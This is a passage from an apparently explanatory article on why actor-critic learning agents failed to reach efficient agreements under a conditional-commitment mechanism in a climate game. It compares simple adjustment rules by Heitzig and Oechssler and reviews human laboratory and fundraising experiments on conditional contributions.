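One could check for such effects by having the trained agents always take their most probable choice instead of drawing at random. To account for randomness in official entries, the organisers ran each simulation ten times under three random seeds (the starting values for the random draws) and computed the mean and standard deviation. The team doesn't describe how it measured payoffs in its own small game.

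### Was it at least a Nash equilibrium?

The total payoff doesn't settle this question either. Mitigation rates of 0.4 each and 0.8 each are both possible Nash outcomes, but the circle also includes the case where one country mitigates at 0.6 and the other stays at 0.3. The total payoff is then 1.469, and the first country gets 0.694, less than the 0.721 it would get by withdrawing its offer.

Both countries can end up at a mitigation rate of 0.4 through offers that are in equilibrium or through offers that are not. If both have offered (0.4, 0.4), a country that withdraws its offer cancels the deal, and its payoff falls back to 0.721. If both have offered (0.4, 0.3), each asks the other for a rate of only 0.2. Either country can then withdraw, drop to 0.3 and get 0.739, because the other remains bound to 0.4.

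The entry omits each agent's payoff and learned offers, which are needed to tell these cases apart. It also omits the mitigation rates, the length of training, the number of runs and seeds, and how much the results varied between runs. The team probably did more than one run, since the author contributions note credits Christoph Pröschel with Monte Carlo simulations of the learning process, which normally involve many repetitions with different random draws.

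The team also seems to have used a lot of computing, since it estimates that its calculations caused about 1.5 tonnes of carbon emissions. According to *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, working through the tutorial and training a baseline model causes about 0.01 kilograms, so the team's total was around 150,000 times as large. However, most of the emissions may have come from running the full climate model, where the team also tested the mechanism.

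Another important omission is the number of offers per agent. The mechanism allows any number, and the team considers up to four typically sufficient. In a later theoretical paper, *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, team member Oechssler (2026) points out that with only one conditional offer per player, play can get stuck at contributions that are better than in the base game but still inefficient. A player with two offers can use one to protect the current deal and the other to propose a better one.

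Oechssler's argument is about players who follow a simple improvement rule, but the same obstacle could affect neural networks. If the 2023 agents had only one offer each, that restriction, rather than A2C, might explain part of the shortfall.

### What the team had expected

The result contradicted a prediction in the main text of the entry. Heitzig had shown in a 2019 working paper that players who repeatedly adjust their offers by a simple rule reach efficient outcomes without communicating. Heitzig and colleagues inferred from this that agents with "more sophisticated reinforcement learning algorithms" should reach such outcomes "even more reliably". In the appendix, they report that the A2C learners failed in an "almost trivial two-player setup" where players using the simple rule quickly reached the optimum.

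The simple rule also did well in the version of the working paper that Heitzig published in 2025. In 100 simulations with three countries, almost all got close to the core within 30 rounds, and the end points were spread over the whole core. The fast convergence to the optimum that the 2023 entry describes for the two-player game may therefore mean convergence to the core in general.

The prediction relied on the A2C learners being "more sophisticated", which was a questionable basis. A neural network can learn more complicated behaviour than the simple rule allows, but it starts with less information. A player who follows the rule knows its own payoff function and chooses its favourite of the outcomes that the others' offers make possible, while an A2C learner has to discover by trial and error which offers lead to good payoffs. The comparison can't separate the effect of what the players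 know from the effect of how they learn.

The team attributed the failure to the "insufficient capabilities" of the prescribed algorithms and was unsure whether they could be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium. In a companion essay for the competition's third track, Heitzig and colleagues suggested other algorithms but did not test them. The experiment is therefore evidence about one supplied version of A2C, with unknown settings, in one game, and doesn't show how well later learners would do.

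Nobody appears to have published the code for the small game, a thesis about the experiment or a rerun with newer algorithms. Two years later, the competition's organisers published a new account of their climate model, *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025), but its protocols are bilateral negotiation and a climate club, not conditional commitments. Zhu and colleagues trained a newer type of learner to make commitments, but with a different mechanism. Oechssler uses no neural learners and doesn't cite the 2023 experiment.

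## Why the actor-critic learners stopped short

Heitzig and colleagues suspected several causes, but the competition didn't let them change the learning algorithm, so they left three untested: that the agents choose at random from a grid of values, that they all change at the same time, and that a better offer is rewarded only after the others have responded to it. The team tried to remedy two other problems, overshooting and the large number of equilibria, by altering the mechanism and, for part of the training, the rewards.

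### A grid instead of smooth movement

The supplied agents give each value on their fixed list a separate probability, and the update does not take into account that 0.5 is next to 0.6. An agent that learns 0.4 is a poor choice may shift probability to a distant value as easily as to a neighbouring one. Heitzig and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because payoffs in a public goods game change smoothly with contributions. They suggest a version of A2C with continuous actions, which would move the chosen number itself up or down.

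The grid alone can't account for much of the shortfall in payoff. Even if its values were 0.1 apart, one of them would lie within 0.05 of the optimal rate of 0.6. Choosing that value would lower the two countries' total payoff by at most 0.0015, while the shortfall was about 0.026.

It is also doubtful that smooth movement would help with offers. Suppose that both countries hold the offer (0.4, 0.4), which means a rate of 0.4 if the average is at least 0.4. Country 1 now considers a small change:

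- If it raises both numbers to 0.41, the average can't reach its new threshold. The deal collapses, and its payoff falls from 0.736 to 0.721.
- If it raises only its own rate to 0.41, the deal survives, but the country pays slightly more and gets nothing for it.
- If it lowers its rate to 0.39, the average drops below 0.4 and the deal collapses.
- If it lowers only its threshold, nothing happens.

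No small change improves the learner's payoff, here or at any other common rate between 0.3 and 0.9. A learner that adjusts its rate gradually could therefore get stuck at the first agreement it reaches, whereas a learner on a grid can at least try 0.6 without passing through the values in between.

Smooth learning does work well in some related games. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) proves that independent policy-gradient learners converge to an equilibrium from any starting point when costs are quadratic and the players in each pair affect each other symmetrically. The climate game without commitments has a similar structure, and smooth learners would reliably find its equilibrium at 0.3. Commitments add better equilibria, but also the sudden drops in payoff.

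### Everyone learning at once

Convergence theorems for single learners usually assume that the environment follows fixed rules, but an independent learner's environment includes other agents whose policies change during training. Heitzig and colleagues repeat this concern in their companion essay and compare it to an old result on learning in games, which showed that players who always respond optimally to each other's latest move can keep cycling through the same moves.

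*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that independent PPO and independent Q-learning have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when neural networks learn simultaneously. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a minimal example in which one agent picks a number $x$, the other picks $y$, and their payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$. If both follow their own gradients in discrete steps, they spiral away from the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$, however small the steps are.

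In that example, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. The interests of two countries with matching offers overlap much more. For such cases, *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging. It shows that policy-gradient learners that start close enough to a suitably stable equilibrium will very probably converge to it, even though all of them are learning.

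Matching offers don't quite meet the condition for this result, which requires every small departure from the equilibrium to lower the payoff of the country that makes it. A country with the offer (0.4, 0.4) can loosen its threshold without changing its payoff. If random updates move the offer to (0.4, 0.2), the country is bound to 0.4 even if the other promises nothing, because its own rate alone brings the average to 0.2. The other country can then withdraw and earn 0.739 instead of 0.736. Once it does, the first country does better by withdrawing too, and the agreement ends. The agents could repeat this cycle, with average payoffs between those of the base game and those of a good agreement.

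A steady average payoff wouldn't rule this out. Garrido-Merchán points out that learners playing rock-paper-scissors can cycle through their strategies forever while their average payoff stays at zero. The 2023 entry gives only a payoff level, so we can't tell whether the agents settled or kept changing strategies.

### An agreement that both must leave together

Heitzig and colleagues believe that learners would do better if they could anticipate each other's next learning step, because an agent that improves its offer gains nothing until the others accept it. They didn't test this, but a simplified version of their game illustrates the difficulty.

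Suppose that each country holds a single offer, either 0.4 if the other does at least 0.4, or 0.6 if the other does at least 0.6. The mechanism checks these conditions against liabilities, so voluntary contributions don't count. If the offers don't match, both countries fall back to 0.3. The payoffs are then:

| | Country 2 offers 0.4 | Country 2 offers 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 offers 0.4 | 0.736 each | 0.721 each |
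| Country 1 offers 0.6 | 0.721 each | 0.748 each |

Both countries would prefer to be at 0.6, but a country that switches alone loses 0.015. If the other country offers 0.6 with probability $q$, switching pays when

$$0.748\,q + 0.721\,(1-q) > 0.721\,q + 0.736\,(1-q),$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 0.36. If the current agreement is at 0.5, which pays 0.745, the threshold rises to about 0.47. The better the existing agreement, the more confident a country must be that the other will move too.

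Learners can more easily leave the starting point, where nobody has made an offer. A country with no agreement has nothing to lose by making a conditional offer, since at worst the offer has no effect. Learners could therefore find some agreement fairly easily and then have trouble improving it.

A country that adds the offer of 0.6 while keeping 0.4 avoids the risk but gets hardly any evidence that the new offer is worth having. If the other country includes 0.6 in 5% of periods through random exploration, the average benefit is 5% of 0.012, or 0.0006. A learner with noisy payoffs could easily miss such a small gain.

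The two-offer game is almost the same as an example in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$, and each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If each chooses $a$ with a probability below one third, both gradients point towards $b$, and the agents end up with 1 instead of 2. This happens because each gradient measures the effect of one agent changing while the other doesn't. Conflict of interest and missing information can't explain it, since the agents share the same reward and can observe everything.

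Whether this happens depends on the starting point. If the countries adjust their probabilities in direct proportion to the expected gain, they end at 0.4 from about a quarter of all possible starting points. If the lower offer is 0.5 instead, the share rises to 44%. With a shared neural network, which the organisers' basic version used, the probabilities of offering 0.6 rise and fall together, but they still fall if they start below 0.36.

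Experiments with other games show the same dependence. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues studied the stag hunt in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026). In this game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe by hunting a hare. Ordinary policy-gradient learners reached the better equilibrium from 27% of starting points, and updates that took the other agent's learning into account raised this to about 42%. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), two agents try to choose the same number, and each is penalized whenever it changes its own. If both always choose zero, no one-step gradient leads to an improvement, although both choosing one would be better.

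### Why a learner might reach 0.4 first

This explanation has a gap. If each country begins by choosing between the two offers at random, $q$ is 0.5. That is above both thresholds, so the learners should move to 0.6.

Random mistakes wouldn't favour 0.4 in this game either. Garrido-Merchán describes a stag hunt in which learners that keep exploring settle on the hare, worth 3 each, instead of the stag, worth 4, because the hare is safer when the partner errs. Here the agreement at 0.6 is safer, because a country loses 0.015 if it stays there while the other moves to 0.4, but 0.027 if it stays at 0.4 while the other moves to 0.6.

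But the real learners had many more offers to choose from. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the earliest stage of training can matter so much. In their stag hunt, each agent gets 4 in the better equilibrium, where both hunt the stag, and 2 in the safe one, where both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Policies are almost uniformly random at first, so hunting the stag earns about 2 on average and hunting the hare about 2.5. Both agents become more likely to hunt the hare, which makes hunting the stag even less attractive.

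The same reasoning applies to the climate game. Suppose each country makes one offer, with its rate and threshold both drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and then mitigates at its liability or at 0.3, whichever is higher. Against such a partner, the best rate to offer is about 0.38, which yields about 0.004 more than making no offer. Offering 0.6 yields about 0.003 less than making no offer. A high offer often becomes binding when the partner gives little in return, or when the partner's own offer would have become binding anyway.

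The first updates would therefore push both countries towards rates just below 0.4. If they also learn to set sensible conditions, they could form an agreement in that region and then face the threshold from the two-offer game. This calculation covers only the first updates, and only a simulation of the whole process would show where it leads. But it shows how learners could stop at about the payoff the team reported without anything going wrong in the training.

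It also suggests that more exploration might not help. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong bonus for random behaviour leaves only one point where the learners can settle. In the two-offer game, a bonus just strong enough to guarantee this would lead both countries to offer 0.6 about 90% of the time, and the total payoff would average about 1.486. With the full range of offers, though, randomness favours low rates, so the same bonus could keep the agents near 0.4.

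The early-training argument doesn't always predict the outcome. Christianos and colleagues found that a variant of A2C whose critic sees the full state of the game failed in their "Climbing" game, where the reward is 11 for the best outcome and −30 for a near miss. But the same variant succeeded in their "Penalty" game, where two of the three actions can earn 10 but average −30 against a random partner, while the safe action averages about 0.7.

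### Overshooting and the attempted repairs

Learners can also agree on too much. If both countries hold only the offer (0.8, 0.8), each gets a payoff of 0.736, the same as at 0.4. Moving down to 0.6 takes more steps than moving up to it. If one country replaces its offer with (0.6, 0.6), the agreement collapses. If it adds the lower offer and keeps the higher one, nothing changes, because the mechanism selects the largest feasible combination. Even after both have added 0.6, they remain at 0.8 until one removes the higher offer. By contrast, two countries at 0.4 move up as soon as both have added 0.6.

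Exploration makes this worse because an additional offer can raise liabilities but never lower them. Heitzig and colleagues therefore let agents rank their offers. The mechanism finds each player's highest-ranked feasible combination, then sets every player's contribution to the largest amount listed for that player in any of these combinations. If both countries rank 0.6 first, the mechanism selects 0.6 even if 0.8 is still on their lists. The strong equilibria stay the same. The team reports that performance improved "somewhat" in the simple game with few players, but gives no figures.

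The variant didn't help when there were many players, because one bad ranking can raise everyone's liabilities. If four of five countries rank 0.6 first and the fifth ranks 0.8 first, all five end up at 0.8. The next version replaced the last step with Borda scoring, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. In the same example, 0.6 would win by four points to one.

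Heitzig proved that the mechanism has a great many Nash outcomes, so agents that each aim for a good one may still aim for different ones. To address this, a further variant let every country replace its top-ranked offer with "a certain form of average" of the others' top-ranked offers. If every country did so, they were supposed to agree on that average.

The entry doesn't give the formula, and it matters with two players. If the average covers only the other players' offers, two countries that both adjust simply swap offers. One that offered 0.4 now offers 0.6 and the other way round, so they still disagree. (In their companion essay, Heitzig and colleagues propose an additional agent that recommends agreements, which could avoid this problem. They didn't test it.)

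The team's last attempt changed the rewards. During early training, each agent received a mixture of its own payoff and the average payoff:

$$r_i' = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_j r_j}{N}.$$

With $\alpha$ close to 1, all agents have nearly the same goal, so the team expected them to find the best joint result and then, as $\alpha$ fell to zero, settle at a nearby equilibrium in the core. The team tried several schedules, all with $\alpha = 0$ for the last third of training, but none significantly improved the final reward. They suspected that the learning algorithm was again responsible and recommended trying the idea with a better algorithm.

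There may be a simpler reason. In the two-offer game, both countries always get the same payoff, so the mixture equals each country's own payoff whatever $\alpha$ is. Altruism can resolve a conflict of interest, but these countries have none and only need to change their offers at the same time.

Altruism may also make commitments unnecessary while it lasts. Without an agreement, the best rate for a country with altruism $\alpha$ is $0.6/(2-\alpha)$, which falls from 0.6 at full altruism to 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.3 at zero. Fully altruistic countries choose the optimal rate of 0.6 voluntarily, so they have little reason to learn which offers would secure it. The agents could therefore learn to reach the optimum early in training without learning how to stay there once they become selfish.

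The main text of the entry sounds more positive than the appendix. It reports that Borda scoring, the adjustment towards the mean and temporary altruism tended to raise ambition. Both accounts can be true, since more mitigation doesn't always mean a higher payoff. If both countries raise mitigation from 0.5 to 0.7, they cut far more emissions, but each country's payoff is still 0.745.

### The algorithm or the mechanism?

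Heitzig and colleagues mainly blame the algorithm, but perhaps A2C did what one should expect and the mechanism was hard to learn.

Recent work gives some support to the team's view by showing that changing only the learner can lead to a better equilibrium. In a gridworld experiment in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary learners tended to stay at a safe but inferior meeting place because they lost 10 points if a partner made a mistake near the better one. Learners that gave more weight to favourable outcomes were better at reaching the optimum. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a similar result for large populations, in which sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the equilibrium with the higher payoff and sufficiently risk-averse agents select the safer one.

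Such optimism wouldn't transfer directly to the climate game. Christianos and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the other agents will do whatever is best for the learner. It found the best equilibrium in all 21 types of two-player, two-action games in which the players agree on the best outcome. In the climate game the countries disagree, since each would most like to stay at 0.3 while the other cuts all its emissions. An optimistic country might therefore hold out for terms that the other would never accept.

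Other evidence points to the game. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reports that in most of the coordination tasks it considers, the expected gradient at the start of training leads away from the best outcome. To study a different problem, the paper makes some of the tasks easier. It cuts the penalty for a failed attempt at cooperation from 0.1 to 0.015 in one task and to 0.02 in another, so that the initial gradient encourages cooperation without any change to the learning algorithm.

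The 2023 team had a similar option. The theory allows CCFs of any non-decreasing shape, but the learners could only submit step functions, which cause the sudden collapses described above. Suppose instead that country 2 offers to match every extra unit that country 1 contributes. If country 1 adds $a$, both add $a$, and country 1's payoff is

$$\Pi_1 = 0.721 + 0.18\,a - 0.3\,a^2.$$

This rises steadily until $a = 0.3$, which corresponds to the optimal rate of 0.6. As long as country 2 keeps its offer, even a short-sighted learner can reach the best joint result gradually. Country 2 would still have to learn to make such an offer, but simultaneous jumps would no longer be necessary.

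The team's results also suggest that A2C is not solely to blame, since ranking the offers helped somewhat without any change to the algorithm. Oechssler also later redesigned the mechanism in response to the risk of getting stuck. But players who follow Heitzig's simple rule do well with the original mechanism, although they know their own payoff functions and can use smoother CCFs. The most likely explanation is that the mechanism and the learners are a poor fit, because the mechanism rewards joint changes to offers while independent learners evaluate each change separately.

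Two experiments could test this. One would start the A2C agents with offers of (0.6, 0.6). If they stayed there, the original problem was finding the best agreement, and if they drifted away, they couldn't maintain it either. The other would keep A2C but let the agents make matching offers. If they then reached 0.6, the step functions were a large part of the problem.

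## Simple adjustment rules and human groups

Two countries stuck at a mitigation rate of 0.4 each can reach an efficient agreement in two moves if they follow the adjustment rule in Heitzig's 2025 article. Under this rule, players change their CCFs one at a time. On their turn, a player

1. works out which combinations of contributions the others' current CCFs allow,
2. picks the combination with the highest payoff for themselves (their favourite point), and
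3. submits a new CCF through that point, offering at least as much as the canonical CCF, which is a single step, and at most as much as the indifference curve.

In the two-country game, suppose that each country offers 0.4 if the other's rate is at least 0.4, so each earns 0.736. Country 1 finds nothing better than this deal among country 2's offers, so the deal remains its favourite point. It then replaces its step-shaped offer with the full indifference curve through that point. If country 2 adds $a_2$ to its selfish rate of 0.3, country 1 will now add as much as $\sqrt{0.6a_2 - 0.05}$ to its own. The outcome doesn't change yet, and country 1 risks nothing, because every deal on the curve is worth 0.736 to it.

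But country 2 can now choose from a menu of rate pairs. Its best option is a rate of 0.569 for itself and 0.634 for country 1, which raises its own payoff to 0.759. The total payoff is 1.495, and the outcome is in the core.

This works only because country 1 offered a curve. If both countries always submitted a single step through their favourite point, each would pick the existing deal again on every turn. Play would stay at 0.4, or at zero if it had started there.

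### In the core after one round

Heitzig's Theorem 3 covers players who always offer the full indifference curve. If payoffs are continuous, all CCFs start at zero, and each player updates once, in any order, the resulting outcome is in the core.

The proof relies on the fact that every player ends up at least as well off as at the favourite point they chose. Suppose some group could still do better by its own actions, with everyone outside it adding nothing. When the last member of this group updated, the others had already submitted their curves. Those curves allowed the group's plan, because the others prefer it to their own favourite points. The last member could therefore have picked the plan but picked something they liked less, which contradicts the rule.

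In the two-country game, country 1 has nothing to choose from on the first turn, so it submits the curve through zero and offers to add $\sqrt{0.6a_2}$. Country 2's favourite point on this curve has rates 0.678 and 0.538, at one end of the core. Country 2 gets 0.772 and country 1 gets 0.721, the same as it had without an agreement.

Heitzig calls this behaviour modest and "not utterly realistic", because a player who moves early will later realise that a smaller offer would have brought them more. Heitzig also states, without giving the proof, that if players choose their CCFs once and for all in a known order and anticipate each other's choices, they reach the same outcome as modest players moving in the opposite order. Country 1 would then get the 0.772.

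If play begins from CCFs that already offer some contribution, one round usually leads to the core as well. In rare cases, play ends outside the core, with some players contributing nothing.

### Holding something back

A less modest player can offer something between the step and the curve. Suppose country 1 opens with half of its indifference curve, so it will add only $0.5\sqrt{0.6a_2}$. Country 2's favourite point is then a rate of 0.45 for both, which gives each a payoff of 0.741. Country 1 has gained 0.020 by holding back, but the agreement isn't efficient, and the countries need more rounds to improve it.

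Theorem 4 deals with such players. At each step, a randomly chosen player submits a random mixture of their canonical and indifference-curve CCFs through a favourite point. *If* the resulting outcomes converge, the limit is in the core with probability one. The proof uses the randomness to show that every player will eventually offer nearly the full curve in two successive rounds, at which point the argument behind Theorem 3 applies approximately.

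The theorem does not establish that play converges, which Heitzig only conjectures. According to its introduction, the article proves that simple individual learning converges to core outcomes. Theorem 3 proves this for modest players, but for the random mixtures the article has only a conditional result and simulations.

These are the 100 runs mentioned earlier, almost all of which came close to the core within 30 rounds. They use the three-country climate example from the opening section. One country updates per round, so each updates about ten times in a run.

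The runs could not have settled at the outcome with the highest total welfare, since it lies outside the core. How much the countries gain in total can also depend heavily on the order in which they move. Heitzig reports that the six possible orders of modest updating lead to the six corners of the core. Working out two of these corners from the payoff formula gives the following gains over the base game:

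| Outcome | Gain of country 1 | Gain of country 2 | Gain of country 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
| Order 3, 2, 1 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Welfare maximum | −5.5 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 21.4 |

The order 3, 2, 1 produces only 60% of the largest possible gain, even though no group can improve on the result. In the symmetric two-country game, every core outcome produces at least 94%. A high total gain was therefore a good test of stability for the neural learners in the 2023 experiment, but it wouldn't be in a game between very unequal countries.

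### Two statements instead of a curve

Oechssler's 2026 paper, marked "very preliminary", proposes a mechanism in which each player makes two statements per round instead of submitting a whole function. Each statement promises a certain contribution if the others' contributions add up to at least a certain amount. An outcome is feasible if it fits one statement from every player. The mechanism picks a feasible outcome at random, or the base-game outcome if there are none. It then rewrites both of each player's statements to match the outcome and shows the players only the rewritten versions.

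Suppose two countries have agreed on 0.4 each. After the rewriting, both of country 1's statements promise 0.4 if country 2 does at least 0.4. In the next round, country 1 can keep one statement and use the other to promise 0.6 if country 2 does at least 0.6. If country 2 doesn't respond, the old deal remains in force. If country 2 makes the same proposal, both deals are feasible, and the mechanism may pick the better one. If it does, it rewrites all the statements at 0.6, which removes the old deal.

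If country 1 could make only one statement, it would have to give up the old deal to propose the new one. A player who avoids immediate losses would never do this, so play would stay at 0.4.

One statement per player is enough when players can contribute only everything or nothing. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, gives an example with five players who have 10 points each. Every point contributed returns 0.6 points to each of the five. Three players have agreed to contribute if at least two others do, and the remaining two never contribute. The three earn 18 points each and the other two earn 28 each. These two can offer to contribute if all four others do. One such offer changes nothing, but once both have made it, all five contribute and earn 30 each. The two could use their only statement for this proposal because they had no existing promise that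 it would replace. The three contributors were already giving the maximum, so they had no larger contribution to propose.

### Cautious improvement

Oechssler assumes that players choose *unexploitable better responses*. A statement pair is a better response if it leaves the player at least as well off as now, provided that the others stick to their rewritten statements. It is unexploitable if no change in the others' statements could bind the player to an outcome they like less than the current one. If the agreement collapses, play returns to the base game, which doesn't count as exploitation. Reischmann (2015) introduced the concept in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, which looks for good behaviour over time rather than good equilibrium properties.

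In the example with five players, suppose four contribute, each on condition that at least three others do, and earn 24. If one of them lowers the condition to two others, nothing changes at first. But if another contributor then drops out, the player who lowered the condition could end up as one of three contributors and earn only 18. A cautious player therefore avoids the weaker condition, because others can exploit it. This caution rules out the drift described in the previous section, where a country loosens its threshold without noticing the risk and the other country takes advantage.

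The proof that play ends at a Pareto-optimal outcome has two parts. First, once the players have an agreement that everyone prefers to the base game, no later round can make anyone worse off. Nobody abandons the agreement, since that would return that player to the base game, and nobody makes a statement that could lead to something worse for them. Second, if the agreement isn't Pareto-optimal, some other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Each player can propose that outcome with their second statement at no risk. There is always some chance that they all do so in the same round and the mechanism selects it, after which play can't go back. Since the number of possible outcomes is finite, the improvements must eventually end.

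(From an agreement that someone likes no better than the base game, that player may withdraw. The group can then make a fresh start.)

Pareto optimality is a weaker result than reaching the core. Take the three firms from the section on the mechanism, and suppose that two of them cut their output by 0.37 each while the third cuts only 0.01. All three earn more than in the base game, and no other outcome is better for all of them, so under Oechssler's rule they can stay there forever. But the two firms that make nearly all the cuts could each raise their profit from 0.57 to 0.63 with a smaller deal between themselves. The CCF mechanism would allow that deal, while Oechssler's mechanism requires a matching statement from the third firm, which would lose by making one.

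The proof also requires players to treat the rewritten statements as a prediction of what the others will do next, even though they know the mechanism may have altered the statements. Oechssler defends this on the grounds that players have no other basis for a prediction and that the rewritten statements never oblige anyone to contribute more than they had just accepted.

The theorem guarantees only that play gets there eventually, which may take a long time. The rewriting deletes every proposal that the others didn't match at once, so all players have to make compatible proposals in the same round. Suppose that the two countries are at 0.4, that rates come in steps of 0.1, and that each country keeps one statement and draws the other at random from the 33 that could take effect without making it worse off. Only three matches would improve on the deal (0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 from both countries),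 so the first improvement would take about 700 rounds on average.

To speed things up, Oechssler suggests having the mechanism always pick the feasible outcome with the largest total contribution. This could bring back the overshooting problem from the previous section, since two countries at 0.8 would stay there even if both proposed 0.6. The original version picks at random, so they can come down.

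### What the rules take for granted

Both rules rest on information and habits that the neural learners didn't have, or had only in part:

| | Heitzig's players | Oechssler's players | Neural learners in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The others' full CCFs | The rewritten statements | The latest proposals, in the organisers' basic version |
| What they know about their own payoffs | The whole payoff function | Which of two outcomes they prefer | Only the rewards they have received |
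| How they choose | Best outcome on offer | At random among safe improvements and harmless proposals | At random, with learned probabilities |
| Built-in caution | Never offer more than the indifference curve | Only unexploitable statements | None |

The A2C learners were probably hindered more by not knowing their own payoffs than by any lack of information about the others' offers, provided that the 2023 team kept the inputs from the basic version. Players who know their own payoffs don't need slow trial and error to find out which offers are worth making.

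The rules also require players to make offers that bring no immediate gain, which a learner that follows its rewards has no reason to do. In the first example, country 1 replaces its step with a curve although its payoff stays at 0.736. Oechssler's players keep trying second statements that usually have no effect.

Both rules randomize only among choices that meet their conditions. While exploring, an A2C learner also samples offers that break a good agreement or bind it to a bad one. The simple rules therefore do better partly because their designer has already decided which choices are worth trying.

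### People in the laboratory

Participants in an experiment learn the payoff formula from the instructions, but they don't have to be cautious or follow any rule, and they may also care about fairness. Reischmann notes that in ordinary public goods experiments, people typically contribute 40–60% of the efficient amount at first and then less and less. Because some cooperation would occur anyway, an experiment on conditional commitments needs a control group that plays without them.

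Reischmann's working paper reports an experiment of this kind with 195 participants in Heidelberg. They played the all-or-nothing game described above in fixed groups of five for 20 periods. In one setting, everybody benefited equally from the contributions and knew it. In the other, each participant had a 20% chance of not benefiting, and participants knew only their own type. Some groups could make conditional offers, while the control groups could only contribute or not. Groups that could make conditional offers contributed significantly more in both settings, mainly because of a difference in the last ten periods.

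Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, also found significantly higher contributions than in control groups. All stable outcomes in their experiment were consistent with the theory of unexploitable better responses, which predicts that stable outcomes are Pareto-efficient.

This doesn't mean everyone contributed. In Reischmann's game with equal benefits, the theory allows four or five contributors. With four, each contributor earns 24 and the fifth player earns 34, so the fifth has no reason to join. The group then gets 80% of the largest possible gain. The result for stable outcomes also excludes groups that never reached one.

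The evidence is more mixed when people can choose how much to give. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let participants send two messages, each offering a contribution on condition that the group's total reached a certain level. With complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto-optimal, and contributions were significantly higher than in the control groups. With incomplete information, contributions were fairly high and didn't decline over time, but the control groups did equally well, so this cooperation can't be attributed to the mechanism.

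The same experiment tested the argument for allowing two messages. Groups that could send only one message contributed less in the early periods but about as much later. A second message seems to help people cooperate sooner, but they don't need it to escape a poor agreement. Perhaps some people accept a short-term loss to propose something better, which Oechssler's cautious players would never do.

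In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022; later version 2024) studied a much simpler commitment. Ninety-six students in Istanbul played in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each received 20 points per period, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to each member. Before each period, they could consent to an agreement that took effect only if all four consented. They also chose what to contribute if it failed. The agreement required each member to contribute all 20 points in half of the groups and ten points in the other half.

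Each member earns 32 points if everyone contributes fully and 20 if nobody contributes. Everyone consenting to the full agreement is a strong equilibrium, but everyone consenting to the half agreement is not, because each member then earns 26 points and all four could earn more by dropping it and contributing everything.

About 80% of participants consented at the start in both versions. An agreement needed all four group members, so only about 41% of groups would have agreed at this rate if people had decided independently. With the full agreement, consent rose, and average contributions were at least 75% of the maximum from the third period on. Ten of the 12 groups reached agreement in more than half of the periods. Kart's (2020) thesis on this experiment, *Conditional Commitments and the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, reports that more than 80% of the groups agreed in some periods,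 although the participants couldn't communicate. With the half agreement, only about half of the groups agreed in a typical period, and average contributions stayed below 50% of the maximum.

After the fee for taking part, participants with the full agreement earned an average of 29.7 points per period, or 81% of the possible gain. Those with the half agreement earned 24.8 points, or 40%. The neural learners achieved about 52% in their own game, probably after thousands of training episodes. But they had to find a good offer among many, whereas people with the full agreement only had to accept the best one. The 2022 version of the study has no control group without commitments, so it shows that the full agreement works better than the half agreement, but not how much either improves on having no agreement.

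The groups with the half agreement faced something like the trap at 0.4. Some participants tried to escape it by refusing consent and voluntarily contributing more than ten points, probably to signal that the group could do better. These attempts appeared during the first seven periods and then faded, as expected when others can take advantage of them. Participants could not make a better offer conditional on the others' consent.

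People also persisted with offers that had failed. A participant who had consented in one period was about 16 percentage points more likely to consent in the next, and whether the group had reached agreement made no significant difference. This persistence may partly reflect lasting differences between individuals. A learner driven by rewards would respond strongly to whether the group had agreed, because consent is rewarded only when everyone else consents too.

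Participants became cautious slowly. The choice that protected them from exploitation was to consent to the agreement but contribute nothing if it failed. At first, only about 15% of participants with the half agreement and just over 20% with the full agreement chose it. By the last period, more than half did in both versions. The full agreement already worked well while many participants still left themselves open to exploitation, so groups of people don't need to be as careful as the theory assumes.

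Unanimous agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. If each person consents with a probability of 80%, all 15 members of a group consent less than 4% of the time. Conditional contribution mechanisms can avoid this difficulty by letting players set their own thresholds. Oechssler reports that Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni (2025) found that the mechanism works in groups of up to 15.

Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker also used a variant in a real fundraiser for Ukraine. Each donor's pledge took effect only if the number of people pledging at least that amount was at least as large as the pledge in euros. A pledge of 50 euros, for example, required 50 people to pledge 50 euros or more. The campaign raised more than 60,000 euros, but it had no comparison group, so how much an ordinary appeal would have raised is unknown.

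## A mediator that acts for agents who commit

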